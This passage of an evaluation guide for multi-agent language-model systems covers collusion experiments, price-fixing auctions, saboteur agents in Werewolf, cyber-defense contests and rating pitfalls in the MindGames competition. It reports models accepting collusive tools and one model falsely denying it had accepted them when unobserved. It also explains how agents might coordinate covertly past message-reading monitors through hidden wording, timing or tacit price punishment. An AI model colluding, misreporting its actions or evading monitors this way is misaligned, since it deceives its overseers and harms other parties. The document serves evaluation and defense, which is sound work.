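The agents in these workplaces received a private channel without asking for it. Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether agents would choose to have one. In their games, one of four players is offered a secret tool, either a private channel or a set of secret hints, and can accept or refuse it. A player who accepts picks a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also agrees. The standard offer openly describes the tool as unfair to the other players.

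Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. When the researchers left out the words about unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 percent of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hints 90 percent of the time. Four newer models were also sensitive to the wording, as the table shows. Each percentage is based on 50 offers.

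| Model | Channel, called unfair | Hints, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout. That seems reasonable when the offer calls the tool unfair, but less so when the wording is neutral. A player who is offered a private channel by the game itself, with no rule against using it, is much like a werewolf joining the night chat. Even calling the tool unfair does not quite forbid it. GPT-4.1 accepted the channel 100 percent of the time when the offer said it came from the game's designer, and 52 percent when it did not, so some models may treat the designer's offer as permission. A cleaner test would state in the rules that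 private messages are forbidden and then offer the channel.

Agents also misreported what they had accepted. The researchers asked the newer models whether they had taken a tool, sometimes telling them that an observer could check the record and sometimes that the observer would see only their answer. Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting a collusive tool every time the observer could see only its answer. It often denied accepting fair tools too, so the denials don't necessarily show that it was hiding collusion. Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting. Evaluators should therefore rely on the software's records rather than agents' reports.

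The researchers measured the effects on play only for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of their games is Liar's Bar, in which players place cards face down and claim the cards are all of a certain rank. The next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver with one bullet in six chambers, and the last survivor wins. Two players can protect each other by never challenging each other's bluffs.

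The allied players challenged claims 31 percent of the time with the private channel and 98 percent without it. They shared their hands in about 80 percent of their messages and promised not to challenge each other in about 74 percent. These messages are better evidence of collusion than the games with hints, because the hints included an instruction not to challenge partners.

The allies' average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, while the other players' fell from 3.9 to 3.1. Both inequalities in the definition hold for these averages, but the allies gained far more than the others lost. The game awards points for emptying a hand without being challenged, so the allies could raise their scores without taking points from anyone. The players in the allies' seats also scored more than the others before the alliance, so comparing the allies only with the other players would credit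 the alliance with a lead that already existed.

The researchers also used Cleanup, in which players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Players can freeze a neighbor for five turns. After two players formed an alliance, the other two almost stopped cleaning and freezing, and their scores leveled off while the allies kept earning. On a scale where 1 means the apples were shared equally, the result was 0.94 without tools, 0.79 with hints and 0.67 with the private channel.

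### Price-fixing in an auction

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes the experiment closest to the example of the two suppliers. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, trade for eight rounds. Each submits a sealed price, and a matched buyer and seller trade halfway between their two prices. The prompts tell the agents to maximize their own total profit. The prompts also describe a messaging system but don't suggest a use for it.

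Sellers often used it to propose minimum prices or take turns making the best sale. In one game, a Grok 4 seller assigned prices of 67, 68 and 68 to the three sellers and asked the others to agree. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4. It was 71 percent for DeepSeek R1, 51 percent for o3, which was judging its own games, 39 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.

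These scores are a language model's opinions about illegality, and a court might disagree. They measure what the agents wrote, not how much prices rose, so a seller's proposal for a price floor may score high even if the other sellers ignore it.

Some of the games that o3 flagged also look more like bargaining than price-fixing. When sellers could no longer message each other, a Claude Opus 4 seller repeatedly arranged with a buyer to ask 40 and bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. Buyers and sellers normally agree on a price when they trade. The arrangement may have shut out rival sellers, which would matter if the prompts had required sealed prices to be independent, but they did not.

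The agents therefore did not disobey an instruction, although sellers who did this in a real market could be breaking antitrust law. The experiment's write-up proposes adding an explicit ban on coordinating prices. An evaluator could then run the auction four ways, with and without the ban and with and without messages. If a ban stops the messages but prices stay high, the agents may have found another way to coordinate, or the high prices may never have depended on the messages.

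### Avoiding false alarms

Two copies of the same model can behave alike without coordinating. They may choose the same price because they reason in the same way from the same information. To measure this, an evaluator can compare sellers in the same market with sellers in separate markets that have the same costs and demand. Suppose two copies choose the same price in 60 percent of rounds when they share a market and in 55 percent when they are in separate markets. Most of the agreement then comes from their similarity, and only the remaining 5 percentage points might come from coordination. Repeating both tests without messages would show whether messaging accounts for that difference.

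Shared information can have the same effect. If every seller's costs go up, each may raise its prices independently. The evaluator can reduce this problem by giving sellers different costs and changing those costs at different times.

To check a judge that reads messages, the evaluator should mix in games known to contain only permitted teamwork, without telling the judge which games those are. Even a fairly accurate judge will raise many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 teams collude, and the judge flags 90 percent of colluding teams and 10 percent of innocent ones. It will flag 45 colluding teams and 95 innocent ones, so about two thirds of its accusations will be wrong.

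Nakamura and colleagues checked their judge against three people who rated 36 transcripts. On whether collusion had occurred, the judge ranked the transcripts much as the people did. It agreed with them less on whether agents had planned to influence or deceive others, and the people also agreed less with each other on that question. Evaluators should therefore use a judge's score to choose which games to examine more closely, not as proof.

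The researchers also knew which two agents might be colluding, but an evaluator often won't. A group of six contains 15 possible pairs. If the evaluator tests each pair with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of accusing at least one innocent pair is about 54 percent. The evaluator should therefore retest any suspicious pair on new games before drawing a conclusion.

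### Finding coordination without messages

A judge that reads only messages will miss agents that coordinate through their actions. Two suppliers can keep prices high if each has learned that cutting its price will make the other cut too. Copies of one model may not need to learn this, since they can sometimes coordinate in a single round without messages.

The evaluator can test for such an arrangement by replacing one supplier with a script that cuts its price for a single round and then raises it again. If the other supplier responds with a short price war and then returns to the high price, it may be punishing the cut to keep prices up. An independent competitor would have more reason to keep undercutting as long as this was profitable. The evaluator should repeat the test with different models as the other supplier, because one model may be slow to react.

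Coordination without an agreement counts as collusion only if the rules prohibit it. A rule against discussing prices does not forbid two suppliers from learning to follow each other's prices. Before the test, the evaluator should decide whether to prohibit only agreements or also coordination that agents reach by inferring what others will do, and tell the agents.

Agents may also hide signals in messages that everyone can read, much as bridge players might cheat by hesitating. To test for this, the evaluator can have another model reword each message without changing its meaning, and deliver all messages after the same delay. If the suspected partners then coordinate less well, the original wording or timing may have carried a signal. As a control, the evaluator can do the same to an innocent team's messages, since rewording can remove details that honest teammates need.

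## Testing a team against opponents that study it

A team that follows the rules can still lose badly to an opponent that has learned its habits. Tournament results may not show this weakness, because the other entrants usually haven't studied the team.

Suppose three opponents in a rock-paper-scissors tournament play rock 40, 50 and 60 percent of the time and split their other moves evenly between paper and scissors. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The table shows the average points per round for three strategies.

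| Strategy | Against the three opponents | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1.00 |
| 60% paper, 20% rock, 20% scissors | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 |

Always playing paper does best in the tournament and worst against a best response, which is to play scissors every time. Random play wins nothing in the tournament, but no opponent can exploit it.

Developers sometimes deliberately tailor a defense to known opponents. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes how the winners of the first CAGE Challenge, a contest in automated network defense, trained one policy against each of two known attackers and a third policy to choose between those two policies. Against a new kind of attacker, the third policy could only choose between two defenses trained against other attackers.

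### From new opponents to a best response

The mildest test uses opponents that the developers did not have while building the team. They should come from different models or methods. This test can miss an exploitable strategy, since a team that always plays paper in rock-paper-scissors will pass if the new opponents also favor rock.

A harder opponent adapts during play. For example, it might open with rock and then always play the move that beats the team's last one. A team that always plays paper would win the first of 100 rounds and lose the rest. Playing each move equally often doesn't protect a team if the order is predictable. A team that repeats rock, paper, scissors breaks even on average against any opponent that ignores past rounds, but it loses nearly every round to one that notices the pattern.

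If the opponent is a language model, the evaluator can put transcripts of the team's earlier games in its prompt. The opponent might then improve just because it understands the game better, so a second copy of the opponent should get transcripts of a different team's games. If the team wins 60 percent of games against the second copy and 45 percent against the first, being studied has lowered its win rate by 15 percentage points.

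Next, the evaluator can fix the team's strategy and train an opponent against it, possibly over thousands of games.

The most severe test is a calculated best response, if the game is small enough to calculate one. Celli, Bongo and colleagues (2019) reported in *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the largest games solved with a leading method of the time had about 800 decision situations per player. Later solvers handle much larger games, but none can list every hint in Decrypto.

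### Opponents trained against a frozen team

The best-known trained attack comes from the board game Go. Beginning in 2022, researchers trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. These opponents won nearly all their games by steering KataGo into positions it misjudged, although amateurs could beat them. Developers later trained Go programs on such positions. This helped against the known attack, but researchers then trained new opponents that beat the defended programs too.

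Training an opponent against a team of language models can fail in ways that make the team look robust. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, placed two factions of three agents, Blue and Red, on a grid. Each faction gathers materials for its own building projects, and agents can attack or steal. The agents follow a written list of rules. A language model repeatedly rewrites the list, and a search program favors versions that do well. A faction's score is

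S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2F

where P is progress on its projects, V is the share of its members that survive and F is the rate at which members attack each other.

At first, the search rewarded Red only for its own score. Red became a second building team, and its score had almost no correlation with Blue's (+0.09) over 30 generations of rewriting. Blue therefore had no real opponent, and a high score would not have shown that it could handle one. The researchers then rewarded Red for its lead over Blue.

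With this new goal, Red searched another 30 generations for rules that would beat a fixed Blue team. It never got ahead, trailing by 0.27 on average and by 0.08 at its closest. But a handwritten 20-line program that walks to the nearest enemy and attacks killed all of Blue by turn 8. If its three attackers all survived without building anything, the formula would give them 0.3 points to Blue's 0.

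The search may have missed this attack partly because of noise, since it judged each set of rules on only two games. In another version, Kumar and colleagues rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score. Blue's score fell to 0.13 by generation 5 but was back at 0.49 by generation 30, as Red's rules drifted toward building again. With five games per set of rules, Blue ended at about 0.18, so the attack was much stronger, though still weaker than the handwritten one.

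Red also struggled to coordinate. In one variant, the researchers cut a lone attacker's chance of success from 25 to 5 percent but set it at 60 percent for an attacker with an ally next to the target. Attacking in pairs could have made Red more dangerous, but the search did not reliably find rules that brought attackers together, so Red's average deficit grew to 0.66. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have credited Blue with a better defense.

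### When one side sees less

Kumar and colleagues also let both factions rewrite their rules in turn, under two conditions. In one, both factions saw the action logs of all six agents. In the other, Red saw all six but Blue saw only its own three. After 30 generations, Red led by 0.267 when both factions saw all the logs and by 0.415 when Blue saw only its own. The table shows how Red's lead changed over those generations.

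| Generation | Both see all six agents | Blue sees only its own three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.225 | +0.264 |
| 10 | −0.034 | −0.038 |
| 20 | −0.033 | +0.503 |
| 25 | +0.256 | +0.111 |
| 30 | +0.267 | +0.415 |

The comparison uses one run per condition and scores each generation on two games, so the final difference of 0.148 could easily be due to chance. At generation 25, Red's lead was larger in the full-information run. In a separate run that did not vary the information, Red was 0.32 ahead at generation 6 and 0.11 behind at generation 12.

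The number of generations Red led is somewhat better evidence. Red led in 25 of 30 generations when Blue saw less, but only in the last six with full information. Still, each generation's rules build on the previous ones, so the 30 results are not independent, and one lucky discovery could keep Red ahead for a long time.

A third condition, in which each faction saw only its own agents, did not produce usable results. The language model wrote rules with syntax errors, and the search kept building on them. That condition could have helped show whether Blue does worse because it sees little or because it sees less than Red.

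Missing logs might make Blue's agents play worse, or might make the search find worse rules for them. An evaluator could separate the two effects by evolving Blue's rules with full information and hiding Red's actions only in the final games.

### A teammate with a different objective

A team member can also become the team's opponent. In the workplace experiments on collusion, two agents formed a coalition with its own aim. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) instead changed one player's objective, but not its role, in eight-player Werewolf. The village had a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. The researchers prompted one player to care only about staying alive in some games, and to make its own team lose in others. They ran 30 games per condition with each of four models: Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini.

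The village won about 71 percent of games when every player had their normal objective. A saboteur on the village's side significantly lowered this rate for every model and in every village role. The largest drop, 57 percentage points, occurred when the seer was the saboteur. The seer could earn trust with true reports and then accuse innocent villagers. A saboteur among the werewolves made a significant difference for only one model, GPT-5 mini.

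A selfish player on the village's side lowered the village's win rate by about 14 percentage points on average, but most of the individual drops were not significant. With 30 games per condition, a drop from 70 to 50 percent has a margin of error of about 24 points, so the study could easily miss an effect of that size. The selfish doctor caused the largest drop of any selfish role for all four models. That drop was significant only for Qwen, but finding it in all four models is stronger evidence than finding it in any one of them. Qwen's doctor protected itself 6 percent of the time normally and 38 percent of the time when selfish, while Gemma's rose from 15 to 70 percent.

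Parts of the design probably exaggerate the harm. The software did not let the werewolves kill the misaligned player on the first night, so every saboteur had time to act. The researchers also excluded normal comparison games in which the seer or doctor was the first to die, but when an ordinary villager was misaligned, either could still die on the first night. Fauchard and colleagues write that reusing the same normal games for every role introduces no systematic bias, but this exclusion seems to favor the normal villages. It probably explains little of the 57-point drop, because the seer was the protected player in the games behind that figure, so of the two, only the doctor could be killed on the first night.

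The other players almost never noticed the saboteurs. Twice a day, the researchers privately asked each player whether anyone was pursuing a hidden objective. For every model, role and objective, more than 90 percent of the answers were no. This may reflect a lack of evidence rather than bad reasoning. Saboteurs voted differently from loyal players but talked much like them, and in this version of the game votes are secret and nobody learns a dead player's role. An evaluator has much better evidence because they can see every vote.

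The study also lacks games in which the misaligned player does nothing. A seer who sabotages the village gives it false reports and also deprives it of true ones. Games with a silent seer would show how much of the damage comes from the missing reports alone.

### Five defenders with partial views

*CAGE Challenge 4* is a later contest in the same network-defense series, organized by TTCP, a defense research partnership of five countries. Five agents defend a simulated military network. Four protect one zone each, and the fifth protects three zones at headquarters. Another zone has no defender, and the attacker always keeps a foothold there.

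Each defender sees the current phase of the mission, which connections are blocked and which should be, and alerts from the machines in its own zones. Ordinary users sometimes set off false alerts. Defenders can send each other 8-bit messages, and entrants decide what the 256 possible messages mean. A zone can have up to 16 machines with two kinds of alert each, so reporting all of a zone's alerts exactly can take 32 bits, or four messages.

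The team starts with 0 points and can only lose them. It loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. Most penalties are between 1 and 5 points, but some rise to 10 in the zone that matters most to the current mission. Restoring a machine also stops its users from working for a while, so the team cannot avoid penalties by restoring everything. The official score is the average over 100 episodes of 500 steps each, always against the same scripted attacker.

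Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues say they designed the contest to test teams that learn by trial and error (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*). The best such team came fifth, according to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which means handwritten rules took the first four places.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited two learned teams, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, that later papers use for comparison. They closely reproduced both published scores, at −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL Expert. When they ran the teams on the same 100 episodes, about 40 points of the 51-point gap came from how many restorations each team ordered. The simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, even if it discards the order because the defender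 is still busy, and the official penalty tables omit this deduction.

Chance also affects the rankings. Two runs of the same team on the same episodes differed by up to 14.9 points, because the team's choices are partly random. The top two entries on the leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart.

Changing the attacker has a larger effect than either of these problems. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) introduced H-MARL and says that the method generalizes across attacker behavior. Rice and colleagues wrote a more damaging attacker by hand and ran both teams against it.

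| Team | Standard attacker | More damaging attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

H-MARL Expert kept its lead, but both teams lost about six times as many points as before. A stronger attacker would lower any team's score, so the evaluator needs to know how much of this loss was avoidable. Rice and colleagues also used a rule-based defender that could see the true state of the network. Judging by their figures, it scored about −270 against the same attacker, so a defender with that information could have avoided most of the loss. But this defender also followed different rules, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage came from the information alone.

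In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against frozen teams. It worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 teams by 628 percent on average, which would make their losses about seven times as large. The handwritten attacker caused a sixfold increase, which is not much less, although the two figures cover different sets of teams. Much of the damage may therefore come from replacing a weak standard attacker. It would make sense to try a few handwritten opponents before training one.

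### Separating the causes of a loss

A team might lose because it lacks information, because one of its members has failed or because its opponent is stronger. CAGE 4 makes it easy to vary these separately. An evaluator can run four versions of a team against two attackers, one standard and one trained against the full team. These scores are invented:

| Version of the team | Standard attacker | Trained attacker |
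|---|---|---|
| Full team | −150 | −600 |
| No messages | −160 | −900 |
| One defender idle | −230 | −720 |
| One defender sabotages | −260 | −960 |

In the first row, the team scores 450 points lower against a stronger opponent. In the second, losing the messages lowers its score by only 10 points against the standard attacker but by 300 against the trained one, so an evaluator who used only the standard attacker might conclude that the messages were useless.

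When one defender is idle, the team loses 80 points against one attacker and 120 against the other, which measures the effect of losing a teammate. When that defender sabotages the team, it loses another 30 and 240 points, respectively. The same defender should be idle in one version and a saboteur in the other, because some zones matter more than others. Replacing that defender with a capable agent from another team would test cross-play instead.

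The trained attacker must stay the same in all four rows. If the evaluator retrained it against the team without messages, the 300 points would combine the effect of losing messages with the effect of facing a better-adapted attacker. Retraining the attacker for each version of the team is a useful second experiment, since a real attacker might also adapt to the team's weakness.

Detecting some of these differences reliably takes more than 100 episodes. Rice and colleagues put the standard error of KEEP's 100-episode average at 6.3 points against the standard attacker and 32.4 against the more damaging one. If the invented team is equally variable and the runs are independent, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 9 points against the standard attacker, so the 10-point drop from losing the messages could easily be due to chance. With 500 episodes per version, that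 standard error falls to about 4 points.

The evaluator should also test what happens when the attacker gets logs of the team's past play while the team keeps its messages and alerts. Kumar and colleagues' comparison changed only what the team could see, so it cannot show how much the attacker gains from reading the team's logs.

If the trained attacker does no better than the standard one, the training may have failed. To check, the evaluator can plant a weakness in a copy of the team, such as a defender that ignores every alert from one machine, and train an attacker against that copy with the same budget. An attacker that misses the planted weakness would probably miss a natural one too. If the developers retrain the team to resist the attacks that worked, the evaluator should train a new attacker from scratch, because the old one can only test whether the team has learned to stop the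 old attacks.

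## Scoring the teams and checking what the score measures

The MindGames competition, held in 2025 in connection with the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, shows how much can go wrong when an evaluator turns wins and losses into a score. Its organizers received 944 agents from 76 teams and released records of 29,571 games. An open stage ran from July to October, followed by a final stage with fresh ratings and separate divisions for small models and for models of any size. The competition aimed to test and advance the "cooperative intelligence" of language-model agents, according to NeurIPS's announcement, *The MindGames Challenge*.

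Only two of the four games, Codenames and Secret Mafia, had teams. In Secret Mafia, two mafiosi play against a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers. The other games were Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide 20 units among three fields, and a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the highest total score wins. Secret Mafia had its own ranking. The other ranking averaged an agent's ratings in the remaining three games, as the table shows for the small models.

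| Team | Blotto | Prisoner's Dilemma | Codenames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 36.8 | 39.3 | 26.6 | 34.2 |
| STARS | 31.8 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
| RLGaming | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.2 | 25.8 |
| Corleone | 17.4 | 29.0 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Odyssean | 5.5 | 18.9 | 25.5 | 16.6 |

The overall averages are not much use for judging teamwork. STARS came second overall but last in Codenames, the only one of these games with a partner. In the open division, In2AI's trained 8-billion-parameter model beat RLGaming's prompted GPT-5 by 38.0 to 37.1. GPT-5 had the higher rating in both Blotto and Codenames, so In2AI won because of its results in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

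### How TrueSkill updates a rating

The ratings come from TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) represents each player's skill by an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ. A player's performance in one game is their skill plus random noise with standard deviation β. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and the team with the higher total wins. New players start with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (about 8.3), and β is half the starting σ.

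After a game without a draw, each winner's rating changes as follows:

μᵢ ← μᵢ + (σᵢ²/c) · v(t)

σᵢ² ← σᵢ² · [1 − (σᵢ²/c²) · w(t)]

Losers' estimates fall by the corresponding amount, and their uncertainty shrinks by the same rule. Here c² is the sum of σ² + β² over everyone in the game, and t is the winners' total μ minus the losers' total, divided by c. The correction factors are v(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t) and w(t) = v(t)·(v(t) + t), where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The less expected the win, the larger v is.

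Suppose a newcomer with σ = 8.3 plays Codenames with a veteran whose σ is 2. Their two opponents are also veterans with σ = 2, and all four players have μ = 25. Then c is about 12.3, t is 0 and v is about 0.80. If the newcomer's team wins, the newcomer's μ rises by 4.5 points to 29.5 and the veteran's by 0.3. The newcomer's σ falls to 7.0. The newcomer would have gained 2.0 points if the team had started 10 points ahead in total, and 7.8 if it had started 10 points behind.

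### Credit within a team

The newcomer gains about 17 times as much as the veteran because TrueSkill's estimate of the newcomer's skill is less certain. The calculation doesn't include who gave the good clues. If partners change often, the ratings will eventually reflect individual skill, since a strong player will keep winning with different people. Results from two agents that always play together show only how good they are as a pair.

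Adding up the members' skills also leaves out how well they work together. Suppose two copies of model A win 60 percent of their games against a fixed opponent, and so do two copies of model B, but a mixed pair wins only 40 percent. TrueSkill can give A and B equal ratings, but no ratings can reproduce the 20-point gap between matched and mixed pairs. The GloVe and Word2Vec agents had this kind of gap in Codenames.

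*The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020) calls this a conceptual problem with TrueSkill. Microsoft later introduced TrueSkill 2 to address it, according to *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Team-based Battle Royale Games* (2021). Most other systems developed since TrueSkill also add up members' ratings, according to *Evaluating Team Skill Aggregation in Online Competitive Games* (2021). Herbrich and colleagues may have seen the problem in their own data from the video game Halo 2. On one test, TrueSkill was better than the older Elo system at identifying evenly matched games between individuals but not between small teams. They suspected that adding up ratings was the cause, because most of the small-team games were capture-the-flag.

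Unequal team sizes cause further trouble. Nikolenko and Sirotkin's *Extensions of the TrueSkill Rating System* reports that TrueSkill works less well when data are scarce or when a team's strength does not grow in proportion to its size. Secret Mafia is an extreme case, because the smaller team has the advantage. If TrueSkill adds up the ratings of six new players, the four villagers have 100 points and the two mafiosi have 50, so it gives the mafiosi a 1.4 percent chance of winning. Mafiosi win often, so the villagers' ratings then fall sharply. If all the players are equally skilled, the two totals can match only when every rating is 0.

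The published ratings look as if this happened. The small-model agents averaged only 14 in Secret Mafia, but between 24 and 27 in each of the other three games. The ratings may still rank the agents sensibly, but a Secret Mafia rating of 14 can't be compared with a Codenames rating of 26.

### Ratings depend on the opponents

Ratings from different player pools are not comparable, even for the same game. RLGaming's small model won 73 percent of its Mafia games and finished with a rating of 27.2. In the open division, the agent Revac_8 won 83 percent and finished with 13.9. RLGaming's higher rating doesn't show that its agent was better, because the two played in different pools. Even within the open division, an agent that won 77 percent of its games had a lower rating (−0.1) than one that won 66 percent (4.7). The higher-rated agent may have faced stronger opponents, or the two may have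 played different mixes of roles.

Agents can also raise their ratings by choosing whom they play. In the open stage of MindGames, some repeatedly beat weak baseline agents that were always online. Herbrich and colleagues saw Xbox players choose their opponents carefully for the same reason. For the final stage, the MindGames organizers mostly matched entrants with each other and kept the baselines' ratings fixed.

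TrueSkill processes games one at a time, so their order affects the ratings. Tungsten, one of the entrants, dealt with this in its own testing by recalculating ratings over 100 random orders of 434 games.

A rating should also come with its σ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using σ to find models that need more games. In the open division's Codenames table, the top-rated agent had a rating of 31.4 and a σ of 6.7 after winning its only game. RLGaming's GPT-5 agent had a rating of 30.4 and a σ of 1.4 after 75 games. Xbox Live displayed ratings as μ − 3σ, which would put the one-game agent at 11.3 and the GPT-5 agent at 26.2. The MindGames organizers instead required at least 30 games to qualify.

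### Games decided by errors

Many MindGames results had little to do with strategy. The organizers counted how many games contained at least one invalid action.

| Game | Open stage | Final stage | What an invalid action led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 0% | the software substituted "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 16.5% | 8.5% | a loss after two in a row |
| Codenames | 85.4% | 38.6% | an immediate loss for an illegal clue |
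| Secret Mafia | 77.9% | 50.3% | elimination after two in a row, or a silent correction |

The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma is partly due to the software, which repaired every mistake. Most errors in Codenames were clues that used a word on the board. In one game, the codemaster gave the clue "sugar" when "sugar" was one of the team's words. Prompts recorded at the end of July 2025 did not include the rule against this, but one from 4 August did. Some of the improvement between the stages may therefore be due to a better prompt.

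In2AI's results in Codenames show why it matters whose error ended a game. Its small model played 69 games in the final stage. The organizers list 31 clean games, 4 that ended with In2AI's own illegal clue and 34 that ended with an opponent's. If the 34 were all wins, In2AI could have won only half of its clean games and still finished with

(34 + 15.5) / 69 = 72%

In2AI won 39 games, or 56.5 percent. If opponents gave away 34 of those wins, In2AI won only 5 of its 31 clean games, which is hard to believe of a leading agent.

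The organizers seem to count a player's partner as an opponent. The records of the five small-model teams add up to 74 four-player games, of which 43 ended with an illegal clue. They also list 129 errors by opponents, exactly three for each of those 43 games. A codemaster who gives an illegal clue has only two opponents, so the third player counted must be the codemaster's own partner, who also loses the game.

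So a third of the 129 supposed gifts were losses. If In2AI had a typical share of losses, it won about 23 of its 34 such games and lost 11. It would then have won about 16 of its 31 clean games, and errors would have raised its overall win rate by only four or five percentage points, not the 22 points from the first calculation.

In Secret Mafia, errors were more common but usually less serious. RLGaming's leading small-model agent made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one other player made an error in 129 of them. In 61 games, another player's error was fatal. The organizers count these games as terminated, although under the rules they describe, the offender is eliminated and play continues. Mafia games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, so players had little time to deceive or deduce.

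A single bad agent may account for much of this. The small-model division had seven ranked agents for six seats, so the same agents met repeatedly. One of them, from the team Order of the Phoenix, made errors in 111 of its 132 games.

The organizers conclude that error survival dominated the Mafia rankings. They are probably right that a high rank is weak evidence of skill at social deduction, but avoiding errors doesn't explain the order of the top teams. Odyssean's agent made no errors and won 46 percent of its games, while RLGaming's made four and won 73 percent.

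A count of invalid actions also misses some failures. Tungsten's first Mafia agent often revealed that it was a mafioso because its reasoning ended up in its public messages. The next version kept the reasoning private and sent only the part meant for the other players. This fix to the software around the model should help a mafioso win, but it doesn't show whether the model coordinates better.

### Averages that hide the roles

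Agents did about equally well in every role in Codenames, but in Secret Mafia they won more often as mafiosi than in any other role. MindGames gave each agent one rating, whereas Foaster gives each model separate Werewolf ratings for the two sides.

The size of the gap is clearest in RLGaming's tests of its open-division agent, which used GPT-5 nano. The team gave the agent a structured record of the game, then estimates of each player's role, and finally advice drawn from games it had played against itself. Its win rate as a villager rose from 16 to 60 percent. Its win rate as a mafioso stayed between 88 and 96 percent, which left almost no room to improve. A village of this size without special roles would win 13 percent of games by eliminating players at random, so the first version's villagers were close to chance even with a doctor and a detective in the game.

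RLGaming reports an overall increase from 52 to 78 percent. These figures fit an equal average of the two sides, with the mafia rate rising from 88 to 96 percent. But mafiosi hold only a third of the seats, and weighting the same results by seats would give an increase from 40 to 72 percent. Evaluators who publish a single figure therefore need to state how they weighted the roles.

### Agents that fit their opponents

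A high win rate can also come from learning the habits of particular opponents. RLGaming reported that its fine-tuned small model had learned to counter specific ways of dividing units in Blotto, and tended to always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the final stage, the model won 1.9 percent of its 257 Prisoner's Dilemma games.

Constant defection lost often, even though a defector never scores less than the player it is facing. The other two players can beat it by cooperating with each other and defecting against it, which earns them 4 points each per round and the defector 2. They can do this even though the game has no official teams.

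In2AI instead varied its opponents during training. It started with one model prompted to be aggressive, cooperative, unpredictable or analytical, and later added GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and a larger Qwen model. Its agent won 98 percent of its Prisoner's Dilemma games. The two teams' methods differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that varying the opponents caused the high win rate.

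### How much could be luck

Entrants had to play at least 50 Mafia games in the final stage. For a team that wins a share p of n games, the Wilson interval gives a range of true win rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If a team wins 25 of 50 games, the interval runs from about 37 to 63 percent. The result is compatible with a team that usually loses and with one that wins almost two games in three.

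The top two agents in the open Mafia division won 43 of 52 games and 41 of 50. The intervals for their win rates are almost identical, at 70 to 91 percent and 69 to 90 percent. Their ratings are further apart, at 13.9 and 7.8, but each has a σ of about 3, so this difference could also be due to chance.

Entrants' own experiments were often smaller. One team split its agent into one part that judged the situation and another that chose the action, and reported that its win rate as a villager rose ninefold, from 8.3 to 75 percent. These percentages fit a test of only 20 games for each version, 12 of them on the village side, with one village win before the split and nine after. The improvement is probably real, since the confidence intervals are 1 to 35 percent and 47 to 91 percent, but its size is very uncertain. On the mafia side, the agent would have gone from two wins in eight games to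 five in eight, which could easily be luck.

These intervals assume that the games are independent. If an agent played all its games with the same few partners, more games would narrow the interval without showing how the agent would do with anyone else. The evaluator can check for this by recalculating the scores with each partner left out in turn. If leaving out a single partner changes the ranking, the evaluator needs to test with more partners.

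### When to distrust a ranking

The MindGames organizers advise treating the ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures if more than about 30 percent of games contain an error and games that end early typically do so before half their normal length.

It is reasonable to use these thresholds to decide when to look at the records, but the organizers chose them to fit four games they had already analyzed. The error rate also depends on the number of players. If each player independently has a 6 percent chance of making an error, 12 percent of two-player games and 31 percent of six-player games will contain at least one. The rate also gives equal weight to a mistake that the software silently corrected and one that decided the game.

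### Frozen opponents

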